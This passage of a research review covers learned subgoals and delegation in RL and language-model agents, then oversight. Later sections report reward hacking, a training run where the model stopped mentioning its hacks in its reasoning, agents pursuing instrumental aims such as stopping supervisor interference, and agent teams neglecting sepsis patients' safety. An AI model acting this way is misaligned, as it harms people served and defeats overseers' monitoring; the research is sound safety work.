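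The extra loops therefore mostly improved the policy's information about the next few pushes and added little to its rough information about distant ones. In levels the policy solved, it used about 6 loops when one push remained and more than 10 when 19 remained. In levels it failed, the number of loops had no clear relationship to the number of pushes remaining. Rusch and colleagues did not edit the representation, so it is unknown whether the information about distant pushes affects what the policy does. Their figures are also not comparable with the 50-step predictions for DRC, because the DRC probes predicted the agent's own future behaviour from a memory that had developed over several moves. That is easier than predicting the best solution from a fresh look at the board.

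In all these agents, later layers, ticks or loops refine the same plan. They are not levels of a hierarchy, because no part of the network receives a target from another part and then pursues it for several moves.

### Are the plans nested?

DRC has something like two levels. According to the path-channel analysis, the network first computes where the boxes should go, then copies each push into the agent's own plan, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand. The agent's channels then compute a route to that square. For example, a planned downward push leads to a route to the square above the box, much as a subgoal from an upper policy would. Since nobody designed this arrangement, it is a better example of emergence than HalfWeg's six levels.

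The network extends a long box route one square at a time rather than recursively splitting it into shorter routes. Its long-term and short-term channels store the same kind of information about different times, so they are not separate levels of a hierarchy either.

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the nearest things to explicit subgoals: a record of which box to move next and a record of which target to fill. Their probes predicted the next box fairly well and the next target less well, but editing this information changed the agent's behaviour as intended only about 5% of the time, and no more than about 15% even under the more lenient test. The network may not use such subgoals much, or the probes may have found the information in the wrong place. The same study's probe for the agent's direction also had a weak effect, and editing the agent-movement channels directly later proved more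 than twice as effective.

Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a DRC agent that played a simplified version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban agent without a recurrent memory. But all these networks process a grid square by square, and the games take place on a grid. It is still unknown whether a more general network would learn to plan in an environment that isn't a grid.

### Subgoals in a model that learned by imitation

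*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence so far of subgoals that last for many steps inside a network with no built-in levels. The network is an autoregressive model, which predicts a sequence one item at a time, as a language model does with words. It learned to predict the actions of expert agents and what the agents would observe next.

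The experts had to visit coloured squares in a certain order, avoiding walls and squares of other colours. In the simpler version, they moved around a 7x7 grid with eight colours. Each task had three subgoals, each a fixed pair of colours to visit one after the other. In the harder version, a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, had to reach coloured squares by controlling its eight joints, and each colour was a subgoal. The training data contained only observations and actions, with no rewards and nothing to indicate which subgoal an expert was pursuing or that there were subgoals.

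After training, linear probes could predict which of four subgoals was current from the grid-world model's internal activity. Their accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle. Perfect accuracy was impossible because an expert's first few steps often fit more than one destination. As the expert got closer and its destination became more obvious, the probes gave the correct subgoal a higher probability.

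Kobayashi and colleagues next tested whether the model could pursue a subgoal on command. They left its weights unchanged and trained a small controller for each subgoal, which altered the activity e in one layer according to

e ← e + Ue

where U is a grid of numbers specific to that subgoal. Switching on the right controllers in the right order made the model complete longer tasks than any in its training, with subgoals in new orders. This worked best when the controllers acted near the middle of the network. The later layers apparently turn an aim such as "go to blue" into individual movements.

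### Finding the subgoals without labels

These controllers depended on labels that said which subgoal applied at each moment. To do without them, Kobayashi and colleagues added a second network, the metacontroller, which had to discover the subgoals for itself. At each step it proposes a new code of eight numbers, z̃, and a switch β between 0 and 1 decides how much of it to use:

zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

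The old code stays in place if β is 0, and the new one replaces it if β is 1. Another part of the metacontroller converts the code into a controller U, which steers the original model. During this stage the metacontroller had access to the whole recorded episode, including future steps. It was trained to make the expert's actions easier to predict, with a penalty for passing on too much information.

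The switch learned to stay closed for long periods, though nothing in the training required it. It stayed near 0 for most of an episode and jumped to almost 1 when the expert moved on to a new subgoal. The timing of these jumps matched the true subgoals almost perfectly, even for the ant, whose movements are continuous.

The discovered codes also had a limited effect in new situations. When the researchers inserted a "go to blue" code partway through an episode, the ant reached blue 36% of the time, compared with 23% without it. In a second test, the ant had to go from one colour to another that had never followed it in training. The right code raised its success rate from 10% to 24%. The researchers had collected these codes from random trials, so better ones might exist.

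Freezing the original model was essential. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained it together with the metacontroller, the switch usually opened only once, at the start of the episode, so a single code described the whole episode without dividing it into subgoals. Option-Critic collapsed in a similar way. The failure of joint training suggests that the original model already contained the useful divisions and that the metacontroller only had to find them.

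### What the subgoals add on sparse-reward tasks

The final experiment used the discovered subgoals for reinforcement learning. The grid-world agent had to complete six subgoals in a row, twice as many as in any training task, and received a single reward at the end. The ant had to visit four colours in an order that contained only unfamiliar transitions, and visiting a wrong colour ended the episode.

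Kobayashi and colleagues first tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that AI developers commonly use to train language models. GRPO varies the model's individual actions and reinforces whatever succeeds. But the model completed the task only about once in a million attempts, so GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce.

The researchers' own method, internal RL, trains a new policy to choose the codes and keeps everything else frozen. The policy can no longer see the future, and it makes a new choice only when the switch opens. This leaves far fewer possibilities to search. An agent picking at random from four perfectly reliable subgoals would find the right sequence of six about once in 4,096 tries. Internal RL learned to complete both tasks with a high success rate, while GRPO and CompILE, an earlier method that also discovers subgoals from unlabelled recordings, still failed after a million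 episodes. The researchers repeated the comparison 30 times, using ten separately trained models.

Another failed version helps explain why internal RL worked. Its switch was always open, so it picked a new code at every step. It succeeded fairly often at the start, so varying the codes was a good way to explore, but it never improved. Training presumably could not identify which of its many choices had led to the reward. Nachum and colleagues had traced most of the benefit of two-level agents to exploration. In these tasks, exploration was not enough, and the agent also needed to make fewer decisions.

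Two of the three features of a hierarchy emerged in this system. Training determined what the subgoals were and when each one ended, whereas HalfWeg's program fixes the timing. The evidence for both features is strong, but the tasks made them easier to find. The researchers had built every task out of reusable subgoals, and the experts followed them faithfully. The ant's expert had also trained with hints about which way to go. Kobayashi and colleagues warn against reading too much into such a controlled setting.

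A deeper hierarchy did not emerge, because the metacontroller adds exactly one level above the original model. The grid world would have been a natural place to look for another level. Each of its subgoals was a pair of colours, so a full hierarchy would contain moves, single colours and pairs. The switch opened only between pairs, so a single code took the agent to one colour and then the next. The original model may represent the first colour as a smaller subgoal within the pair, or it may have learned each pair as one long routine. A second metacontroller working within each pair could help to distinguish these possibilities, but nobody has yet reported trying it.

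## Do language-model agents learn to split tasks into nested subtasks?

HalfWeg and DRC started with random parameters, but a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before any reinforcement learning. Much of that text shows tasks divided into parts, as in recipes, project plans, worked solutions, and programs in which one function calls another. If the model splits a research question into five smaller ones, it may be imitating that text. Experiments on language models can therefore show whether rewarding good results changes how a model divides tasks and whether the divisions become nested, but not that nested subtasks emerge from scratch.

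A programmer can also write the division of work into the software around the model, for example by having one call draft an outline and a separate call write each section. Or a user can prompt the model to divide the task. Neither involves learning to divide tasks, but prompted models provide a baseline for measuring the effect of training.

### Prompted recursion

A recursive language model (RLM) works on a long text without reading it all at once. The text is stored in a programming environment, and the model writes Python code that looks at parts of it, splits it up and sends the pieces to further model calls. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder this way without extra training. They varied how many layers of calls the model could make below itself. With a limit of 0 it could only write code, with a limit of 1 it could call ordinary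 language models, and with higher limits it could call other RLMs. One layer of delegation corresponds to two levels in a hierarchy like HAC.

OOLONG asks questions that depend on nearly every line of a long text, and OOLONG-Pairs asks about nearly every pair of entries. The scores are out of 100:

| Layers allowed | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs |
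|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Extra layers helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, although that test has only 20 questions. Qwen3-Coder did worse with two or three layers than with one on both tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent syntax errors, which do more damage when every call can write its own faulty code. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports that one layer helped DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 on complex tasks, but with two they made many redundant calls and performed much worse.

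The prompt also matters. On LongCoT-Mini, a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems alone, 50.6% as an RLM, and 65.6% as an RLM with hints about how to divide them. More than half of the improvement came from people telling the model how to split the work.

### Rewarding only the top agent

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used reinforcement learning to teach its Kimi K2.5 model to delegate. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an orchestrator that can create subagents, give each a subtask and run them at the same time. Each subagent has its own memory and returns only its results. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and used fixed copies of the model from earlier in training as subagents. Training both together would have been less stable, and when a task failed, it would have been unclear whether the orchestrator had divided the work badly or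 a subagent had made a mistake.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first part of the reward is for creating subagents, because otherwise the orchestrator may settle into doing everything itself, a problem Moonshot calls serial collapse. The orchestrator could exploit this reward by creating subagents for pointless subtasks, so the second part, r_finish, rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The last part, r_perf, measures how well the agent did the whole task. Moonshot reduced the weights on the first two parts, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only r_perf counted. The orchestrator therefore did not discover delegation unaided, since Moonshot rewarded it for delegating at the start.

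Moonshot also limited "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each group. If the orchestrator takes one step and its three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the total is 31 critical steps instead of 53. Moonshot never instructed the model to work in parallel in the training prompts, but it chose tasks that one agent would struggle to finish within its step limit.

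On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for K2.5 as a single agent. But a single agent that discarded its history when the history grew too long scored 74.9%. Most of the swarm's advantage on this test may therefore have come from keeping each agent's memory short, which does not require dividing the task. On WideSearch, where an agent collects many separate facts, the swarm scored 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for the single agent, and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast.

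Kimi's announcement says the swarm operates "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows". This is fair for the subtasks, which the orchestrator chooses as it works, but the swarm has only one layer of delegation. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests such systems, also defines an agent swarm as a single orchestrator with subagents. Moonshot has since made its swarm larger. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, reports that K2.5 used up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps, and its successor K2.6 up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, but these figures don't measure layers of delegation.

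### Does training make models recurse?

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab were the first to train a model specifically to act as a recursive language model (RLM). They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a much larger one, using 1,000 examples of the larger model acting as the top agent of an RLM. Qwen3-8B's scores rose by a median of 28%, but the larger model had chosen how to split the tasks in those examples.

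Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, applied reinforcement learning to RLMs with one layer of delegation. They trained only the top agent, on short tasks, then tested two models on eight harder benchmarks. The weaker model, Qwen3-30B, improved its average score from 15.3 to 22.3, but the share of its runs that included any delegation fell from 49.5% to 35.8% as it learned to rely more on ordinary code. The stronger Qwen3.8-27B improved from 46.1 to 48.5. It delegated in about the same share of runs, but its average number of calls per run rose from 87 to 214.

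Rewarding a model for results can therefore make it delegate less if it is not already good at delegating. The flat versions of these models, with no extra training, averaged 22.6 and 30.5. The stronger model had nearly all of its advantage over the flat version before reinforcement learning began.

A version called RLM-27B delegated far more, in 97.4% of its runs, and averaged 58.5. It learned by imitating solutions to artificial tasks, using strategies that another model, Claude Opus 5.5, had worked out. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.8-27B on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, rewarding good answers without providing the strategies, it delegated in only 45.2% of runs and averaged 52.9.

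They then removed the limit on depth and gave RLM-27B four tasks in a row, each of which it had to solve to unlock the next. It solved these tasks 97.5% of the time on their own, so four independent attempts would all succeed about 90% of the time, but it completed the series only 55.2% of the time. It worked through all four as a single agent, with a growing history to keep track of, although it could have handed the later tasks to a fresh copy of itself.

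A hint to use nested delegation lowered the success rate to 47.2%. Training on examples of it raised the rate to 77.5%, with three layers of delegation. So nested delegation helped here, but the model did not start using it just because it was available. The examples also taught one particular pattern, solving the first task and passing on the rest, which makes a chain of agents rather than a branching tree like HalfWeg's.

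### Rewarding every level

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a model at every level of the hierarchy. Their method, RAO, gives an agent a function that launches another copy of the model on a subtask. The copy can launch copies of its own, up to a set limit. As in HalfWeg, one network serves several levels, but here the model decides whether to delegate, what to delegate, and how many copies to launch. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) builds similar calls into text generation, so a model can pause, solve a subproblem in a fresh context and continue with only the answer.

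Every agent in the resulting tree receives a reward:

R = s + λ × (average success of the subagents it launched directly)

Here s measures success on the agent's own subtask. With λ = 0.4, an agent that solves its subtask and launches three subagents, two of which succeed, receives a reward of 1 + 0.4 × ⅔ ≈ 1.27. Gandhi and colleagues averaged the subagents' success because, when they rewarded the number of successful subagents instead, the model launched more and more of them on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate collapsed. They set λ to zero in two of their three main tests, so the model received no extra reward for delegating.

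In a crafting game called TextCraft-Synth, the agent reached 89% success when each subagent was rewarded for its own subtask, and 79% when every subagent received the top agent's reward. Training also gave each layer of the tree equal weight. Without this, the many agents at the bottom dominated training, and success fell to 75%.

TextCraft-Synth resembles crafting in the video game Minecraft, but with invented items. To make an item, the agent needs ingredients, which it may first have to make from other ingredients. Gandhi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on recipes with four to six stages, then tested it on recipes with seven to nine. The recursive agent solved 88% of the harder tasks, compared with 20% for a flat agent trained on the same recipes. The flat agent solved 48% even when it had 25 attempts at each task and needed only one to succeed.

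The agent delegated more deeply on harder recipes. It used up to 10 layers in testing, where the limit was 12, though training had allowed only 6. On Oolong-Real, which asks questions about long game transcripts, nearly all successful runs used one layer, which was enough to give each subagent a piece of the text. Unlike in HalfWeg, the depth, timing and content of subtasks could all change during training, and depth varied with the task.

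But several features of the setup encouraged nesting. The game's recipes are already trees, so an agent can divide a task well by delegating each ingredient. A function in the game also reports how many stages an item needs. The prompt described delegating ingredients as "highly recommended" and suggested that subagents delegate in turn on complex tasks. The model sometimes did so before training. Each agent in the tree could take only 25 steps, whereas the flat agent needed an average of 252 on the hard tasks it solved, so a recursive agent had little chance of solving such a task without delegating. Training clearly improved the model's use of recursion and extended it beyond the depth it had practised, but it did not introduce the idea.

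The comparison with a flat agent also does not show how much the deeper layers contributed. Running the trained agent on the same hard recipes with limits of one, two and three layers would help measure this, provided it was allowed more steps when it had fewer layers.

DeepDive, a set of web research questions, is less obviously recursive. The recursive agent answered 20 of 50 questions (40%) and the flat agent 12 (24%). On questions both could answer, the recursive agent used about 28 times as much text. On the questions only it solved, its average depth was 4, the maximum allowed, so it might have gone deeper with a higher limit. On a much easier email search task, recursive and flat agents ended up performing about equally well.

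### Turning solved goals into skills

HERAKLES has only two levels but can still build complex skills out of simpler ones. Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which an agent collects materials and makes tools. Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, chooses a subgoal at the upper level, and a network with 2 million parameters chooses the moves at the lower level. Reinforcement learning trains both at the same time.

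At first the upper level can call mostly single moves. Suppose it learns to place a table by calling a series of moves that collect wood and then put the table down. The lower level trains on the whole series until it can place a table by itself. The upper level can then call "place table" as a single skill on the way to making a pickaxe. A separate network estimates which skills the lower level can perform reliably from the current position, and the upper level chooses mainly among those.

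Each skill can build on earlier ones, so the learning is nested, but the finished agent never has more than two levels. Once the lower level has learned a skill, it no longer calls the simpler skills used to learn it. Carta and colleagues supplied the 17 goals and a reward for each, so the agent learned how to combine goals but did not invent them.

The flat baseline used the same language model to choose single moves. After 250,000 steps, HERAKLES collected four pieces of wood 91% of the time and the flat agent 7%, although neither had trained on that goal. The flat agent did better at making a wooden pickaxe, 75% against 47%. HERAKLES made a wooden sword, another goal it had not trained on, 40% of the time, and the flat agent never did. HERAKLES's results on both tools varied widely between its five training runs. Across all 17 goals, HERAKLES improved more slowly than its rivals at first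 but overtook them as they stopped making progress on harder goals.

The table compares the systems that used reinforcement learning:

| System and task | Layers of delegation | Limit | Levels trained | Score | Flat baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.5, BrowseComp | 1 | 1 | Top | 78.4% | 60.6% (74.9% when discarding history) |
| RLM with Qwen3.8-27B, eight benchmarks | 1 | 1 | Top | 48.5 | 30.5 (no extra training) |
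| RAO, hard recipes | Up to 10 | 12 (6 in training) | All | 88% | 20% |
| RAO, Oolong-Real | Mostly 1 | 2 | All | 0.320 | 0.203 |
| RAO, DeepDive | About 3 to 4 | 4 | All | 40% | 24% |
| HERAKLES, four pieces of wood | 1 | 1 | Both | 91% | 7% |
| HERAKLES, wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | Both | 47% | 75% |

### Strategy in the text of a solution

A single model might also develop a hierarchy within its own reasoning, without launching subagents. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* that this happens when models learn to solve mathematics problems. In their account, a model first becomes reliable at steps such as arithmetic, then improves mainly by exploring strategies.

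To measure this, they had to separate strategy from execution in the text. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. "Let's try a different approach" is a typical strategic phrase. They counted every word in the phrases they kept as planning and all other words as execution.

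Wang and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in eight models. Early in training, the models quickly became more certain about execution words. The variety of strategic phrases rose over a longer period, along with accuracy and solution length. The first phase was short or absent in some stronger models. They also report that a training method giving extra weight to planning words beat standard methods.

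These results show that the two kinds of wording change differently during training, but not that one level of the model sets goals for another. A phrase such as "let's try a different approach" does not specify the new approach, and the model may have settled on its next step before writing the phrase. Longer solutions also leave more room to change course and check work, so the growing variety of phrases could be a result of longer reasoning instead of its cause. The success of the training method is better evidence that these words matter, but they could matter only because they mark points where a solution can go in several directions.

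A stronger test would change the strategy partway through a solution and check whether the model followed the new one to completion. Kobayashi and colleagues did something similar when they inserted subgoal codes into their model. Even passing such a test would not show that the hierarchy arose from reward alone. Wang and colleagues use "emergent" in their title, but they say that reinforcement learning rediscovers a structure the model inherited from human-written solutions.

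### Long plans in Sokoban

Language models have also attempted Sokoban directly. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced the game to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the storage square at the other and a single box between them, so the solution is to keep moving in the same direction. They tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B on corridors of 5 to 100 squares, rotated to face four directions, with eight attempts at each. The models had to write out the whole solution without seeing the board change.

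Accuracy fell sharply once a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. Monti and colleagues think the main cause was miscounting. A model with a 2% chance of miscounting at each square would count 25 squares correctly about 60% of the time, but 100 squares only 13%. Some models also repeated the same reasoning until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens (short pieces of text).

The researchers then let GPT-5-mini describe the corridor to a conventional planning program, which would find the moves. This helped only modestly, because the model often got the corridor's length wrong. The program did all the planning, so planning could not have been the obstacle in those cases.

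SokoBench therefore mainly tests counting and keeping track of a position. A corridor has no alternative routes to compare and no order of pushes to work out, so an agent could fail at 30 moves and still plan well in a puzzle with a shorter solution, or pass at 100 moves without being able to plan. The three models date from 2025, so their results do not set a limit for current models.

They also don't set a limit for agents that receive feedback. On the hard recipes that both RAO's agents and the flat agent solved, RAO's agents took an average of 694 steps, shared among many copies of a small model, and could check the inventory as they went. A comparable test in Sokoban would give a language model an emulator and let it delegate parts of a puzzle, then compare it with a flat agent with the same emulator and total computation.

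## What does this mean for understanding and controlling more capable planners?

A hierarchical agent picks an intermediate target before it chooses the actions to reach it, so a supervisor could look at the target and decide whether to let the agent continue. But most evidence about learned subgoals comes from small puzzles and simulated robots, while the agents that people most need to supervise are large language models.

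### Subgoals as points of oversight

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to cut its data storage costs, and the agent's upper level sets the subgoal "the 2019 backups no longer exist". A manager who reads this can stop the agent before it deletes anything. With a flat agent, the manager might have to work out the aim from a series of commands, and the first few might look harmless. A program could do some of the checking, such as by blocking any subgoal that removes a backup.

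Such a check would be easy to write for Sokoban. HalfWeg predicts a whole board before it chooses its moves, so a short program could reject any landmark where a box is stuck in a corner that isn't a storage square. For a plan of up to 128 moves, a person could look at just the seven landmarks that are 16 or more moves ahead. But HalfWeg couldn't replace a rejected landmark, because its network always predicts the same landmark for the same problem. A system that proposes several subgoals, like kSubS, would work better with such a check. Pastukhov presents landmarks as a way to solve puzzles, and nobody has tested them as a means of oversight.

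kSubS also produces readable subgoals when it proves inequalities. Each subgoal is a statement that the program still has to prove. In one example from Czechowski and colleagues, the first subgoal fills a whole line, the third is 0 + a = a × 1, and the last is a = a. Anyone who knows basic algebra can see that the problem is getting simpler and that it ends in something true. If every step follows the rules, it doesn't matter how the program found the proof. Outside mathematics, how an agent reaches a subgoal often matters as much as the subgoal itself.

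### Where this oversight could fail

The most important subgoals may be the hardest to read. A supervisor would gain most from checking the top of a hierarchy, because each decision there affects everything below it. But Pastukhov describes HalfWeg's landmark pictures as easy to interpret only at the two lowest levels. A supervisor who could read only those levels would be checking the plan four or eight moves at a time.

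The lower level may also do something other than what the subgoal describes. HalfWeg's emulator shows any difference before the agent makes a real move, but an agent acting in the physical world would have no such warning. Where a subgoal is a learned code, its label may not reliably predict what the agent does. For example, the simulated ant usually failed to reach blue even when Kobayashi and colleagues inserted the "go to blue" code.

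Even an accurate subgoal can leave out what matters. For example, "The storage bill is 20% lower" sounds acceptable, but the agent could achieve it by deleting the backups. To rule this out, a supervisor has to either read more of the hierarchy, at lower levels, or anticipate what could go wrong and add conditions to the subgoal.

Researchers can sometimes see or change what an agent is about to do without explicit subgoals. They did both with DRC's plans, but DRC usually recovered from a bad edit once they stopped editing. An agent might similarly return to a harmful plan after a supervisor corrects it, so one edit might not be enough.

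### Reading plans in large models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives supervisors something like a readable plan. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, tested how much this helps catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers would not want. A monitor based on GPT-4o was much better at spotting hacks in coding tasks when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

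Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew as much as the signs of hacking did, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

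In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty is why the model stopped mentioning hacks in the other run. Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The same thing could happen to explicit subgoals, though no experiment has tested this. If training penalised the upper level for every subgoal that reviewers rejected, the upper level might learn to propose subgoals that looked acceptable while the lower level behaved as before. In feudal learning, a command means only the behaviour it has come to produce in the sub-manager, so a harmless-looking command could come to produce harmful behaviour. Blocking bad subgoals without training on the reviewers' decisions could reduce this risk.

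Written reasoning may also become less useful even without any penalty. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to explain whole networks to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

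One newer approach translates a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns the numbers inside a model into a written description, and the second reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. Both are trained to bring the reconstructed numbers closer to the originals. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Other methods supported these findings.

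However, this training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could mislead a human reader and still score well if the second copy can decode it. Anthropic already uses similar tools in its monitors, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Researchers had an easier task in Sokoban than they would in a large model, because they knew in advance what a plan would look like and could check it against the rest of the game. A large model's plan could concern almost anything, including events weeks away. DRC shows that training can produce a plan that people can find and change, but evidence from a 10x10 grid does little to support the hope that large models store their plans in an equally accessible form.

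### Harmful aims that nobody specified

Reading an agent's plans matters partly because a harmless goal can lead to harmful subgoals. An upper level trained on the task reward learns to choose whatever subgoals increase that reward, and harmful ones can do so. Getting more money or computing power would help with many tasks, and so would preventing a supervisor from interfering. An agent can arrive at these subgoals without the designer asking for them, and it is more likely to do so if it is better at finding useful subgoals.

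*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, sets out the theory of a related problem. Training is a form of optimisation because it searches through possible parameters for a network. The resulting network usually does no such search itself, and an image classifier, for instance, can have a low error rate without one. But training could also produce a network that runs its own optimisation algorithm, for example by searching through possible plans. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer.

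"Risks from Learned Optimization" examines when training will produce mesa-optimizers and what objectives they will have. It uses the term "inner alignment" for the problem of getting the right objective. This is a problem because safety properties of the training process may not carry over to the network.

An agent can set harmful subgoals without any failure of inner alignment. If it deletes backups to lower the storage bill, it may be pursuing the objective that training rewarded. Inner alignment fails when the agent has learned a different objective that happened to match the reward during training. For example, if the largest files in training were always junk, the agent might learn to search for ways to remove large files, then delete a customer database after deployment. Correcting the reward could help with the backups, but in the database case the reward was already correct.

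HalfWeg offers little evidence about mesa-optimizers, because Pastukhov wrote its search procedure by hand. DRC is more relevant because it learned its way of finding routes through ordinary model-free training. This makes learned optimisation more than a theoretical possibility, whether or not DRC's method counts as a full search.

DRC even shows a small mismatch between its reward, which favours short routes, and its selection process, which favours routes that connect early and strongly. Both usually favour the same route in normal play, but they favoured different routes in a situation that researchers set up artificially.

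Sokoban cannot show how dangerous such mismatches could become. The agent can only walk and push boxes, so the worst it can do is fail to solve a level. It has no supervisor to deceive, no resources to acquire and no way to interfere with its reward.

### Subtasks without the wider purpose

Dividing a task creates another risk, even if every part of the agent has learned the intended objective. A lower level that is rewarded only for reaching its subgoal isn't trained to detect when the whole plan is going wrong. Feudal learning deliberately rewards lower levels this way, under a principle called reward hiding.

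*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in teams of language models. In the main test, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. They couldn't meet both targets, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445.

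In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In another, a manager agent split it into eight parts and gave each to a separate coder. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model, and the researchers ran most versions about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

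More capable models did not always have larger gaps. When agents had to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models. A developer therefore cannot rely on tests of a single agent, or of a team doing a different task, to predict how a team will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for others to deal with. Another model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. The researchers then estimated how much of each improvement over the ordinary team these behaviours could explain:

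| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught (points) | Gain left after accounting for the behaviours | Share explained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system who could change any file. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the task, seems instead to have made each coder more cautious. Having both was most reliable. The explanation fits the sepsis results well, but the model that read the records already had each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

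Reviewing each coder's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Vetoing subgoals one at a time may fail in the same way, because a supervisor could approve eight reasonable subtasks and still end up with a program that sends sick patients home. Somebody also has to test the parts together and have the authority to change them.

These teams had one layer of delegation, and the researchers told the manager to divide the work. Trained delegation can go much deeper. RAO's agents used up to 10 layers on the crafting recipes. Each extra layer could leave the agents at the bottom with less information about the purpose of their work, but nobody has measured whether safety gets worse with depth.

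### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers could also try to remove the incentive for harmful multi-step plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose doing this by limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action that earns nothing can still be worthwhile if it makes later rewards larger. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on

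rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but the foresight has to come from the overseer, who gives this approval without seeing what the action leads to.

This training method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more actions together produce an undeserved reward that none of them would produce alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

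They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods:

| Setting | What the agent should do | The multi-step hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write ten tests, then code that passes them | Write correct but very easy tests |
| Loan decisions | Remove the applicant's nationality from an application, then decide on the loan | Hint at the nationality in the rewritten application |
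| Grid with a camera | Push one box into a hole | Block the camera with a box, then push both boxes in |

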